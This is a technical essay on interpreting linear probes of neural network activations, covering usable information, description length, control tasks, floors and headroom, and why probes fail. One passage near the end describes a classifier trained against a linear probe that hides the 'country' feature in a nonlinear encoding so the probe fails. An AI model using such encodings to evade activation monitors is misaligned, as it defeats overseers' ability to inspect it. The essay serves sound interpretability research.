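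Recovering a text from a language model's last-token vector seems to be much harder. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained neural networks to do this for about 24 hours on a modern GPU. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, they recovered 35% of the tokens in texts of 16 tokens, but only 5% in texts of 512. Vectors from small untrained models gave almost the same result on the longer texts. Weak decoders can't fully explain these results, because the same method recovered 34% to 77% of the tokens from networks trained to reproduce their input.

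Image classifiers show a similar pattern. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well a linear decoder can reconstruct small patches of a layer's input from that layer's output. In seven of nine networks, R² was close to 1 for the first layer and 0.1 to 0.4 for the last, excluding layers that process only one position at a time. More flexible decoders recovered more from layers that compress their input, so these figures are lower bounds on how much of the input can be recovered.

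A vector can fully determine a prompt even when a well-resourced decoder recovers only one in twenty of the prompt's tokens from it. We therefore can't usefully say how much information the activations contain without specifying who will extract it and how.

### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what the reader can compute. Its example is an intercepted message in code. By Shannon's measure, the coded message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the decoded one, since unlimited computation could break the code, but it is nearly useless to a reader who can't break it.

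Let V be the set of prediction rules that the reader can use, for example all logistic regressions. Each rule f turns a reading R into a probability for each possible value of T. Xu and colleagues define

H_V(T | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[R](T) that any rule f in V achieves

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

where H_V(T) is the same quantity for a reader who sees no reading. The second line is the usable information, or V-information. It has the same form as mutual information and becomes identical to it when V contains every possible rule. The set must include rules that ignore the reading, which ensures that usable information is never negative.

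The mutual information between a layer and a target T can exceed the information a linear probe can use. Suppose a layer has two activations, a and b, each +1 or −1 at random, and T is whether they have the same sign. The pair determines T, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But the best logistic regression on a and b assigns a probability of one half to every case, so the usable information for a linear probe is 0. Now suppose the next layer also provides |a + b|, which two ReLU neurons can compute. This value is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ, so a linear probe can now extract the full bit.

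Usable information can therefore increase from layer to layer, violating the data-processing inequality. This explains why, in Alain and Bengio's image classifier, probes on deep layers made far fewer errors than a probe on the raw pixels. The deeper layers held no more information about the object than the pixels did, but a linear probe could extract more of it.

Familiar scores such as R² fit into this framework. When T is a quantity and the reader may use only linear predictions with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, the usable information equals R² times the variance of T. Xu and colleagues also prove that one can estimate usable information reliably from a sample if V is not too flexible, whereas estimates of mutual information are unreliable for vectors with many dimensions.

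*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of this measure for single cases, which compares the probability the reader assigns to the correct label with and without the reading. If a probe raises this probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the reading is worth log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reading is worth −2.32 bits, and the reader would have done better to ignore it. A probe that is right nine times in ten, and always 90% confident, averages 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits, as in the table above.

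### Description length

Restricting the reader to linear probes does not always prevent memorisation. In *The Hittite problem*, Arora imagines a network that stores each word of its vocabulary in a separate coordinate, which is 1 for that word and 0 for all others. A flexible probe could learn to pick out the nouns by memorising a list, and so could a linear probe, since it would have a separate weight for each word. The difference between nouns and verbs would then count as usable information even if the network did nothing with it.

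One difference between memorising a list and finding a pattern is how much data it takes. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turn this into a measurement. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations for a set of words, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a first small block of t₁ labels without any compression, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both then fit the same probe to that block. Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block, they refit the probe on everything sent so far, and so on. The total is

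L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe fitted on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next one. If the activations have a simple relationship to the labels, the probe predicts well after a few blocks and the message is short. If the probe has to memorise, every new word costs extra.

Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, with real part-of-speech labels and with fake ones. They made the fake labels by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech.

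| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, fake labels | Thousands of bits, real labels | Thousands of bits, fake labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer with context | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |

On the word vectors, the probe is more accurate for the fake labels. This makes sense because a fake label depends only on the word, whereas the real one can depend on the context, as with "love", which can be a noun or a verb. The real labels still have a much shorter description length. Of ten probes of various sizes and shapes, eight were more accurate for the fake labels on this layer, but all ten gave a shorter description length for the real ones. A second way of coding the labels, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly, gave similar results.

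Pimentel and colleagues object to choosing probes that are bad at memorising, since memorising words is part of knowing a language. Description length seems to meet this objection fairly well, because it allows memorisation but counts the bits it takes. But the total depends on the number of labels and the type of probe, so it is useful only for comparisons that hold both fixed.

### A series of ever narrower readouts

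Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, followed one piece of information from a network's middle layers to its answer. They gave language models premises and a candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion follows, YES or NO. The 600 valid conclusions came from 30 logical structures, each written for 20 topics. Each valid conclusion had an invalid counterpart that differed by one change in meaning, usually a negation.

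The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES for all 1,200 conclusions, so it was right half of the time and its answers conveyed 0 bits about validity. But before choosing a token, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. The margin, which is the YES logit minus the NO logit, ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. A linear probe on layer 18 reached an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures absent from its training data. The probe's accuracy was 89.8%, which would correspond to about 0.52 bits per conclusion if its errors were equally common for valid and invalid conclusions.

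The margin is also a linear readout, a weighted sum of the final layer's activations whose weights come from the model's output layer instead of from labelled examples. If the model has to choose between YES and NO, it answers YES whenever the margin is positive. The final activations determine the margin and the margin determines the answer, so each step can lose information about validity but cannot add any. A linear probe on layer 18 beats the margin in experiments, but the inequality does not guarantee this.

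Most of the loss happened in the last step. Valid conclusions tended to have larger margins than invalid ones, but every margin was positive, so all the conclusions fell on the YES side of the threshold. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 of the logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Changing this one number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Placing the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and requires no labels, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions are valid.

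Showing the model four worked examples had much the same effect. Accuracy rose to 81.4%, the average margin moved to almost exactly zero, and the ranking of the conclusions stayed largely the same. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%, higher than any threshold achieved, so the reasoning probably added something to the computation.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
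| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the linear probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

In the larger models, the probe's advantage over the margin shrinks to about 0.01. The 8B model's written answers are worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 responses contain neither YES nor NO. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers have called hidden knowledge is available in the output logits. That is a fair reading of these results, but they come from artificial problems in English and from models of at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

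Changing the threshold cannot fix a margin that ranks examples in reverse. When the prompt asked for arbitrary labels ("B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one), the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options, meaning it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. This margin is as informative as one with an AUROC of 0.97, but the user has to reverse it.

Some of the probe's success did not depend on logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and left only the candidate conclusion, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were included. Negated sentences were especially easy to spot. The premises mattered most when the invalid conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped, where the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

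They therefore built a second task in which the candidate answer alone does not reveal whether it is correct. An ant follows instructions on a grid ("move 3 units left; move 2 units up"), and the candidate states where it ends up. Every wrong candidate is the correct endpoint of some other path, and a probe that saw only the candidate scored exactly 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin reached 0.538 and the probe 0.581, both near chance. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. Reassuringly, the method did not find a large gap between probe and answer where the model could not do the task.

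The advantage of internal access disappeared when the models wrote their own conclusions instead of judging someone else's. For the 4B model, with two other language models judging correctness, probes on the activations predicted which conclusions would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.82 to 0.84, while a baseline that used ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete, reached 0.95 to 0.97. This baseline is an example of what Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls a floor, the score that simple inputs already make possible. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are recognizable from the text alone. Combining the activations with the ten text features did not improve the predictions.

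## Does a high probe score show that the model computed the property?

A linear probe does very little arithmetic. In a network of width 4,096, it takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, whereas a model with 8 billion parameters performs billions of multiplications for every token. So if a probe can read off the answer to a problem that takes a lot of computation to solve, the network must have done nearly all of that computation. This is the best reason to treat a high score as evidence that the model computed the property. The argument is much weaker for many properties that researchers probe, because the answer takes little computation or the text reveals it.

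### The argument from computational work

Suppose a network takes as input a large number n, the product of two unknown primes greater than 3, and a linear probe on its activations predicts the remainder when the smaller prime is divided by 3. This remainder is 1 or 2, about equally often, and n's own remainder does not help predict which. The obvious method is to factor n, which takes far more computation than the probe's weighted sum. If the probe is nearly always right, the network has probably done most of the factoring, even if nothing in it corresponds to that particular remainder.

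Memorised answers would undermine this inference. The probe may have memorised its training examples, and the network's own training data may have included the same products and their factors. Testing on newly generated numbers addresses both possibilities.

A shortcut in the input would undermine it too. Suppose the label is whether the two primes add up to a multiple of 3. A perfect probe for this label would be no evidence that the model had factored n, because the label can be worked out from n's digits. The primes add up to a multiple of 3 exactly when, divided by 3, one leaves remainder 1 and the other leaves remainder 2, which happens exactly when n leaves remainder 2. The sum of n's digits leaves the same remainder as n. For 35 = 5 × 7, the digits add up to 8, which leaves remainder 2, and the primes add up to 12, a multiple of 3.

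The probe may also do the last step of the computation. If a network represents two numbers a and b along separate directions, a linear probe can predict a + b with an R² of 1 even if no layer has added them. This matters most for easy problems, where the weighted sum may be the whole computation. For a problem as hard as factoring, a network that leaves only a weighted sum to the probe has already done almost all of the computation.

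*An experiment on hidden cognition*, a forum post, describes training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to compute whether a user profile met a rule. Each prompt began with a short profile, and the model learned to include the word "surprise" in its answer whenever the profile met the rule. A man met the rule if he was employed and had a doctorate, or if he was unemployed and married. A woman met it if she was a premium user with a secure connection, or a non-premium user of any age other than 45.

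Before this training, the best linear probe predicted with 74% accuracy whether a profile met the rule. A probe can reach that accuracy without the model computing the rule. Given the frequencies in the data, answering yes for every woman who has a secure connection or is not 45, and no for everyone else, would be right 72% of the time. A weighted sum of the separate fields can produce these answers.

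After training, the probe reached 100% at layer 13, which no weighted sum of the fields can do. An employed, unmarried man with a doctorate and an unemployed, married man without one both satisfy the rule. An employed, married man without a doctorate and an unemployed, unmarried man with one do not. Each pair contains one employed man, one married man and one man with a doctorate, so any weighted sum gives the two pairs the same total. No threshold can then have both men of one pair above it and both men of the other below, so the model's layers must have combined the fields in some other way.

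The author then trained the model to answer normally regardless of the profile. The behaviour disappeared after about 200 examples, but a probe was still about 90% accurate. After 10,000 examples, probe accuracy was still about 85%. The author was unsure what 90% meant, and the argument from work does not settle the question. An intermediate score might come from remnants of the rule, other combinations of the fields that the model computes anyway, or both.

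The argument also requires some idea of how hard the property is to compute. There seems to be no useful lower limit on the work it takes to tell whether a sentence is true or how old a user is, so for properties like these, researchers have to compare the probe with simpler ways of getting the same score.

### Control tasks

One simpler way is to memorise each word's label, as in Arora's example of the list of nouns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how well a probe can do by memorising. They fitted the same kind of probe to random parts of speech, the fake labels that Voita and Titov later reused. The network cannot have computed random labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember its label. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels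 minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer with context | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real labels and 21.6 points more accurate on the random ones. Its slightly higher accuracy on the real labels may therefore reflect a greater capacity to memorise. But the linear probe also memorises a good deal, since it gets 71% of the random labels right. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes, randomly switches off some of their inputs during fitting. It did not reliably make the nonlinear probes more selective. Shrinking the hidden layer made them more selective and barely reduced their accuracy.

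Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may only make it easier to recognise individual words.

Critics have questioned what the control score measures. Pimentel and colleagues note that a lookup table with no fitted weights solves the task optimally by returning the label a word had in the training data, or the most common label if the word is new. The best possible control score therefore depends mainly on how many test words also appear in the training data. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that when the model's weights were random, control accuracy fell substantially for all three probing methods tested. Control accuracy must then depend on both the probe and how easily a word's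 identity can be recovered from the activations.

So selectivity seems reasonable for comparing probes on the same activations, but less reliable for comparing layers or networks. It also detects only one kind of shortcut. Many English adverbs end in "-ly", and a probe could use that pattern to label words it has never seen. The random labels contain no such pattern, so a probe that relies on word endings can be highly selective even if the network has only preserved the spelling.

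### Random networks and reverse R²

Alain and Bengio's untrained network raises a different problem, since its random layers had learned nothing and still made a probe more accurate.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains this with the theory of random features. A wide random layer computes many arbitrary curved functions of its input, and with enough of them, some weighted sum comes close to almost any smooth function. According to the paper's proposition, for any chosen error limit, a wide enough set of random features will very probably allow a linear readout within that limit. The width sufficient for this grows in proportion to the number of properties, and it is greater when they depend on the input more irregularly.

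The argument from work still holds for properties that depend very irregularly on the input. The factors of a number depend on its digits in this way, so a random network would presumably need an enormous number of features to support a probe for them. But position, size and brightness vary smoothly with an image, and random features may well be enough for a probe to read those.

Kutluozen and colleagues used a simulation to test how wide an untrained network must be for linear probes to recover properties of its input. They drew two numbers at random between −1 and 1, turned them into 256 cosine waves, and fed the waves to a small two-layer network. They fitted linear probes to recover the two numbers. With an untrained network, the probes' R² approached 1 at a width of only about 100, as high as for a network trained to report the numbers. The usual score, which they call forward R², therefore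 did not distinguish the two networks.

Their first remedy is to predict in the opposite direction, from the properties to the activations. Let z be the list of properties, h the activations, W and μ the best-fitting weights and constants, and E the average over inputs. Then

reverse R² = 1 − E‖h − Wz − μ‖² / E‖h − E(h)‖²

Reverse R² is the share of the activations' variance that the properties account for linearly. Suppose a network of width 100 holds two properties in two of its activations and 98 unrelated numbers of the same variance in the rest. A probe can recover both properties perfectly, so forward R² is 1, but reverse R² is 2/100 = 0.02.

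In the simulation, the untrained network's reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. At width 1,024, all three networks had a forward R² of 1, but reverse R² was 0.99 for the network trained with a penalty on large weights and 0.78 for the one trained without it. Reading a property from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so the penalty favors networks in which the two numbers account for more of the variance.

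The second diagnostic, spectral concentration, measures the extent to which the activations' main directions of variation are linear functions of the properties. The third tests whether a probe fitted under one set of conditions still works under another. A network should do well on all three if its activations consist mostly of linear encodings of the chosen properties. Kutluozen and colleagues call this a linear world model.

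To see where real networks fall, they drew 10,000 scenes of four people and two animals, each in two visual styles, and probed for the twelve coordinates of the figures' positions. The table gives the results for DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer from Meta, and for the same architecture with random weights.

| | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.19 | 0.02 |
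| Reverse R² as a share of its maximum | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation with true positions in the other style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Twelve properties can linearly account for no more variance than the twelve most variable directions contain, which sets the maximum in the third row. Training clearly changed every measure, but the positions still account for less than a fifth of the variance. The other five vision transformers gave similar results. Within the DINOv3 family, the largest model had a higher forward R² than the smallest (0.91 against 0.86) but a lower reverse R² (0.17 against 0.26).

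Reverse R² can also be high for a network that has learned nothing. On dSprites, a set of simple images of single shapes, a randomly initialized DINOv3-B/16 scored 0.61 and the trained one scored 0.09. A few factors account for much of the variation in such images, so a network whose representation stays close to its input scores high. A low reverse R² is also no evidence that the network failed to compute a property, because reverse R² measures how much of the representation the properties take up. The network could use a lot of computation to produce an answer and then store it along a single direction with little variance.

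The most informative result on this question is a control by Kutluozen and colleagues, who fitted linear probes to the images themselves, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. For the scenes with people and animals, the pixel probes had a forward R² of 0.995, higher than for any of the trained networks, including DINOv3-B/16 (0.91). They also scored higher than DINOv3 on dSprites (0.50 against 0.42) and on a set of simple 3D scenes (1.00 against 0.96), and scored lower only on more realistic images of objects (0.64 against 0.85). DINOv3's 0.91 therefore doesn't show that it works out where things are, because a weighted sum of pixels locates them better without any computation by the network.

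### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg turns the comparison with the input into a scale. The floor is the best score that a stated set of simple input features allows, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe with an R² of 0.6 has a U of 0.5 if the floor is 0.55 and the ceiling is 0.65, but a U of 1 if the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 0.6. A negative U means the simple features predict the property better than the activations do.

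Garg first tried this on a problem where both reference points can be calculated exactly. A statistician who combines many studies of the same effect gives each study a weight of 1/(σ² + τ²), where σ² is the study's reported sampling variance and τ² is the variance of the true effect between studies, which the statistician has to infer from how widely the results scatter. Garg trained small transformers to estimate the overall effect from 32 simulated studies, then probed them for the logarithm of the total weight. The floor uses only the reported sampling variances, so the headroom is what a network can gain by inferring τ².

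Garg then changed the data so that most of the scatter came from sampling noise. In the largest model, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, and the error of the model's own estimates rose twelvefold. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because noisy studies contain less information about τ². The probe recovered 78% of the headroom before the change and 82% after it, so the lower R² and larger error don't show that the model had stopped inferring τ² properly.

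Only subtracting the floor would have suggested a decline. With linear readouts throughout, the activations improved R² over the sampling variances alone by 0.58 before the change but by only 0.31 afterwards. The headroom also halved, so dividing the improvement by the headroom removes the apparent decline.

The result concerns only what one can read from the activations. Before the change, the models' error was within 3% of that of an ideal estimator that is told τ². Afterwards, the largest model's error was about twice the ideal. Some of the extra error is unavoidable, since the model has to infer τ² from poorer evidence, but the model might also have used what it inferred less well.

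On the same scale, the results are mixed for scGPT, a network trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. These measurements vary partly because cells differ and partly because of technical noise, which depends on how deeply each cell was sequenced. Garg probed for a quantity that depends on both, and set the floor using sequencing depth alone.

| Data | Probe R² | Floor | Ceiling | Share of headroom recovered |
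|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, one donor | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Blood cells, several donors | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| Breast cells | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Lung cells | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.47 |

Measured against the headroom, scGPT represents the two sets of cells nearly equally well. Its raw score is much higher for the first set because sequencing depth alone already gives 0.60 there. scGPT seems to encode real differences between cells, but only about a quarter to a little over half of what the data would allow.

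### Four published claims

Garg also recalculated the evidence for four well-known claims about language models, using floors computed from the inputs without a language model. In principle, the inputs contain all the information the network had, so the floor measures usable information, or what an ordinary classifier can learn from the surface of the text. If a probe scores above the floor, the difference must come from the network's computation or from what it learned in training. The ceiling can be estimated only for Othello, so Garg set it to 1 in the other cases, which can only understate a positive U.

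| Property | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 to 0.91 | 0.70 to 0.77 |
| Coordinates of places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 to 0.86 | 0.63 to 0.75 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 | −0.17 to 0.04 |
| Othello board, black or white, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello board, mine or theirs, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
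| Truth, from number comparisons to translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's age, gender, education and status | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 | Too little headroom |

The first three rows give R², and the others give accuracy.

**Places.** Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) concluded that Llama-2 represents the coordinates of places because linear probes can predict them from the activations at the end of a place's name. Garg's floor, which uses only the short runs of letters in the name, does surprisingly well, partly because some names include a state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". The worldwide and US probes still score far above it, so the claim holds at those scales. The network probably contributes by recalling where places are, which is different from working out an answer.

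The claim does not hold for New York City, where borough names and numbers in the text predict location as well as the probes do. The 70-billion-parameter model's score is within the margin of error of the floor set by these text features, and the 7-billion-parameter model's score is below that floor. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models might form maps of individual cities, but a larger model might also just make better use of the words in an address. Their own tests support this second explanation, since the probes did only slightly better than chance on boroughs left out of the training data.

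In Othello, a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over, so a disc often changes colour after it is placed. Garg built three floors for predicting what is on each square, none of which computes these flips. With only the move number and the square's position, accuracy is 0.62. Information about the most recent moves raises it to 0.66, and a record of who placed each disc raises it to 0.80. The linear probe for black and white scores 0.74, which recovers 33% of the headroom above the first floor but falls below the third. Anyone who compared the probe only with the first floor would have concluded that the network tracks the board.

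The probe for "mine" and "theirs" recovers 92% of the headroom above the strictest floor, which shows that the network does track the board. Adding the activations to the record of who placed each disc raises a linear probe's accuracy by 0.18 for these labels, but does not raise it for black and white. The results differ because a disc's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the player to move and which colour that player has. A weighted sum cannot combine two yes-or-no facts in this way, as in the earlier example of whether two activations have the same sign. A nonlinear probe reaches 0.89 for black and white, but that score alone does not show how much of the combining the probe did.

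**Truth.** *The Geometry of Truth* reported directions that separate true from false statements across different subjects. Within a single set of statements, Garg's floor, which uses only words and runs of letters, is mostly near chance. But it reaches 0.97 to 0.99 on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, so a high probe score on those statements is little evidence that the model computed truth.

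The claim holds up well for transfer between subjects, which is much better evidence because wording learned from one subject seldom helps with another. Probes fitted to both kinds of number comparison classified Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy. Probes fitted to statements about cities and their negations reached 96% and 99% on negated translations. The floor was at chance in both cases.

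However, this depends on fitting the probe to both kinds of statement. A text classifier trained only on "larger than" statements gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the number pairs that make the first kind true make the second kind false. The published probe for the 13-billion-parameter model gets only 7% of the "smaller than" statements right. It seems to have picked up which number is larger, which matched truth perfectly in its training data. The probe for the 70-billion-parameter model gets 55% right, little better than guessing.

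**User attributes.** Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes can read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A simple text classifier reaches 0.92 to 0.98 on the same conversations, which were written by language models playing users with a given attribute and evidently made the attribute obvious. The classifier's accuracy drops to between 0.76 and 0.90 when it is trained on one model's conversations and tested on another's, so it probably relies partly on the writing model's style. The probes' accuracies are not good evidence that the network has an internal model of the user, though it may have one. Finding out would take conversations in which the user's words do not reveal the attribute.

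All of these verdicts depend on the floor. A better text classifier would raise the floor and lower U, so a probe that passes has only been shown to beat the simple methods that Garg tried. When the floor is close to the ceiling, U is too unstable to be useful. For user attributes, U ranges from −1.17 to 0.27, although every probe is within about four points of its floor.

### When a high score is good evidence

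The evidence is easiest to interpret when the experiment is designed to keep the floor low, as in Villuri and colleagues' ant task. The forum post *Whack a mole with a broken hammer* describes another such design. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, read about 4,000 invented logs of someone using a login page. Linear probes predicted the state of the session, such as "logged in" or "locked", which the logs never named. The probe was right 88.6% of the time, but a classifier that used only the text reached 76.9%.

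A more informative comparison uses only the points in the logs where reordering the same events would have changed the state. At those points, no method that ignores order can exceed 60.4% accuracy, and the probe reached 80.8%. A probe on a network with random weights did much worse. Another control, with meaningless labels that depended only on how the log was phrased, showed that probes on early layers partly memorised the templates behind the logs. The investigation therefore moved from the fourth layer, which had the highest accuracy, to the eighteenth.

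These results are good evidence that the model keeps track of order, but weaker evidence that it follows the login page's rules, because a method that looks only at the latest login or logout might also beat 60.4%. A series of floors like Garg's for Othello would show how much of the gap such a method can close.

A high score is good evidence that the model computed the property when the test cases are new to both the probe and the network, and the best simple methods applied to the raw input score much lower. If the claim is that the network learned the computation, a probe on an untrained network of the same design should score much lower too. The test data also needs cases where the labels differ from their likely stand-ins. For example, "the first number is larger" matches truth in statements of the form "x is larger than y", but not in statements of the form "x is smaller than y". The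 probe itself computes a weighted sum, but this matters less the harder the property is to work out from the input.

When these conditions hold, we can conclude that the network has done most of the computation needed to derive the property, or one very close to it, on inputs of the kind tested. The size of the network's contribution depends on the gap between the probe's score and the highest baseline, so a score of 0.99 against a baseline of 0.98 is much weaker evidence than 0.80 against 0.50. Only interventions can show whether later layers use the result.

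## What does it mean when a probe finds nothing?

When a probe scores near chance, the simplest explanation is that the network does not represent the property. The network may also encode it nonlinearly or at another layer or token, or the probe may have had too few examples or skewed ones. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a text's activations almost surely determine the text, and therefore every property of it, so a property is rarely absent in the strict sense. In practice, a network lacks a property if no readout of realistic power can extract it from a realistic amount of data.

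Sometimes we can tell from a model's answers that it has information a probe failed to find. Lee and colleagues describe experiments in which a linear map predicted a country's capital from the model's vector for the country, but failed to predict a company's CEO from the vector for the company. The models had learned both relations well, so the information about CEOs must have been encoded in a form the linear map couldn't read, or somewhere the researchers didn't look. Linear maps tended to work for pairs that often occurred together in the training text.

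### Too few examples, or the wrong ones

In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) fitted probes for gender, race, religion and age in six language models. When every sentence mentioned the attribute (with "man" or "woman", for example), AUROC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only 30% of the sentences mentioned it and the rest had random labels, AUROC for the same models fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

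Most of this drop is simple arithmetic. In 49% of the pairs that AUROC compares (0.7 × 0.7), neither sentence mentions the attribute, so the probe can only guess. If it ranks every other pair correctly, its AUROC is 0.51 + 0.49/2 = 0.755. When a share α of the examples carries a clear signal, the highest possible AUROC is

½ + α(2 − α)/2

A more powerful probe would not help, because the remaining sentences contain no information about their labels.

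If 5% of sentences carry the signal, even an ideal probe can reach an AUROC of only 0.549. A small test set is not enough to distinguish this from chance, since with 50 positive and 50 negative cases a useless probe's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.058. By Hai and Li's formula, an 80% chance of detecting the signal requires roughly 870 test cases, and more in practice because a fitted probe performs worse than the ideal one. If there are fewer cases, Hai and Li recommend calling the test "underpowered" instead of calling the model "unbiased".

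Skewed training examples can also hide a property from a probe. Hai and Li resampled the training sentences so that gender correlated with whether the sentence was about a profession or a personality trait. The probe's AUROC on balanced test sentences fell from 0.699 to 0.615. The size of the effect is uncertain because they drew only one training set at each level of skew, and the results at intermediate levels were noisy.

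### The wrong layer or token

In the sentences with a diluted signal, the last layer was never the best one to probe. Choosing the best layer raised AUROC by 0.9 to 6.0 points, and the best layer was 1 or 2 in five of eight cases. Early layers probably represent demographic words well because these words are part of the text's surface. Lee and colleagues report that, for more abstract properties such as truthfulness and sycophancy, probes on a 28-layer model did best at layer 15. A null result at one layer is therefore weak evidence about the others, and scanning all of them takes little extra computation.

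Attention brings in information only from earlier tokens, so a probe cannot succeed if it reads a token that comes before the information it needs. Given "Paris is in Germany", a probe on "Paris" cannot detect whether the statement is true, because "is in Germany" comes later.

### Properties that no weighted sum can read

A linear probe can miss a property that the activations fully determine, even with the right layer and plenty of data. The standard example is exclusive-or, where two activations a and b are each +1 or −1 at random and the label is whether they match.

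| a | b | Match? | a + b − 1 | a × b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | no | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | no | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | −3 | 1 |

The linear score a + b − 1, with a threshold of zero, classifies three of the four cases correctly, and no linear score can do better. As with the rule about employed and married men, for any linear score the two matching cases add up to the same total as the two non-matching ones, so no threshold can separate them. The product ab, with the same threshold, classifies all four correctly.

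Every linear score here has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, so an accuracy of 75% is not evidence of partial success. Reversing the signs of both a and b leaves the label unchanged and reverses the order of the scores, so each correctly ranked pair has a wrongly ranked counterpart. When Lee and Kondor embedded this problem in 64 dimensions, a linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.501 and a quadratic probe had 1.000.

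A course on AI safety set a puzzle about a small text classifier that hides a property in another way. The classifier detects eight features of short texts, such as whether they mention food or a country. Linear probes on one of its 64-dimensional layers had AUROCs of at least 0.995 for seven of the features, but only 0.487 for countries. A small neural network trained on the same activations scored 0.987 for countries, so the layer did encode that feature.

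The solver first checked whether "country" was a logical combination of two other features, and found no combination that matched it better than chance. A quadratic probe worked well, and nearly all of its success came from one direction, close to the one the linear probe used for food. The network had stored food in the sign of the coordinate along the food direction and country in its size. The coordinate was positive if the text mentioned food, and its size was near zero if the text mentioned a country. The squared coordinate alone predicted countries with an AUROC of 0.976, although food and countries were statistically independent in the data.

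The puzzle was artificial, but a network can also learn such an encoding from a training penalty. The solver trained a second classifier that was penalized whenever a linear probe could detect mentions of countries. The classifier placed the texts that mentioned countries in two separate clumps, with the other texts between them. The linear probe's AUROC was 0.519, and the nonlinear probe's was 0.974. So a developer who trains a model to make a linear probe fail may change only how the model encodes the property.

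### Polynomial probes

Both examples needed only squares or products of activations. Lee and Kondor give a principled reason to extend linear probes in this way, based on the fact that a network's coordinates are partly arbitrary. At the final layer, a network computes its output scores by multiplying h by a fixed matrix Λ. A second network could hold Ah instead, for any invertible matrix A, and multiply it by ΛA⁻¹. Its outputs would be identical because ΛA⁻¹Ah = Λh. Shifting h by a constant vector also leaves the outputs unchanged if the output biases compensate.

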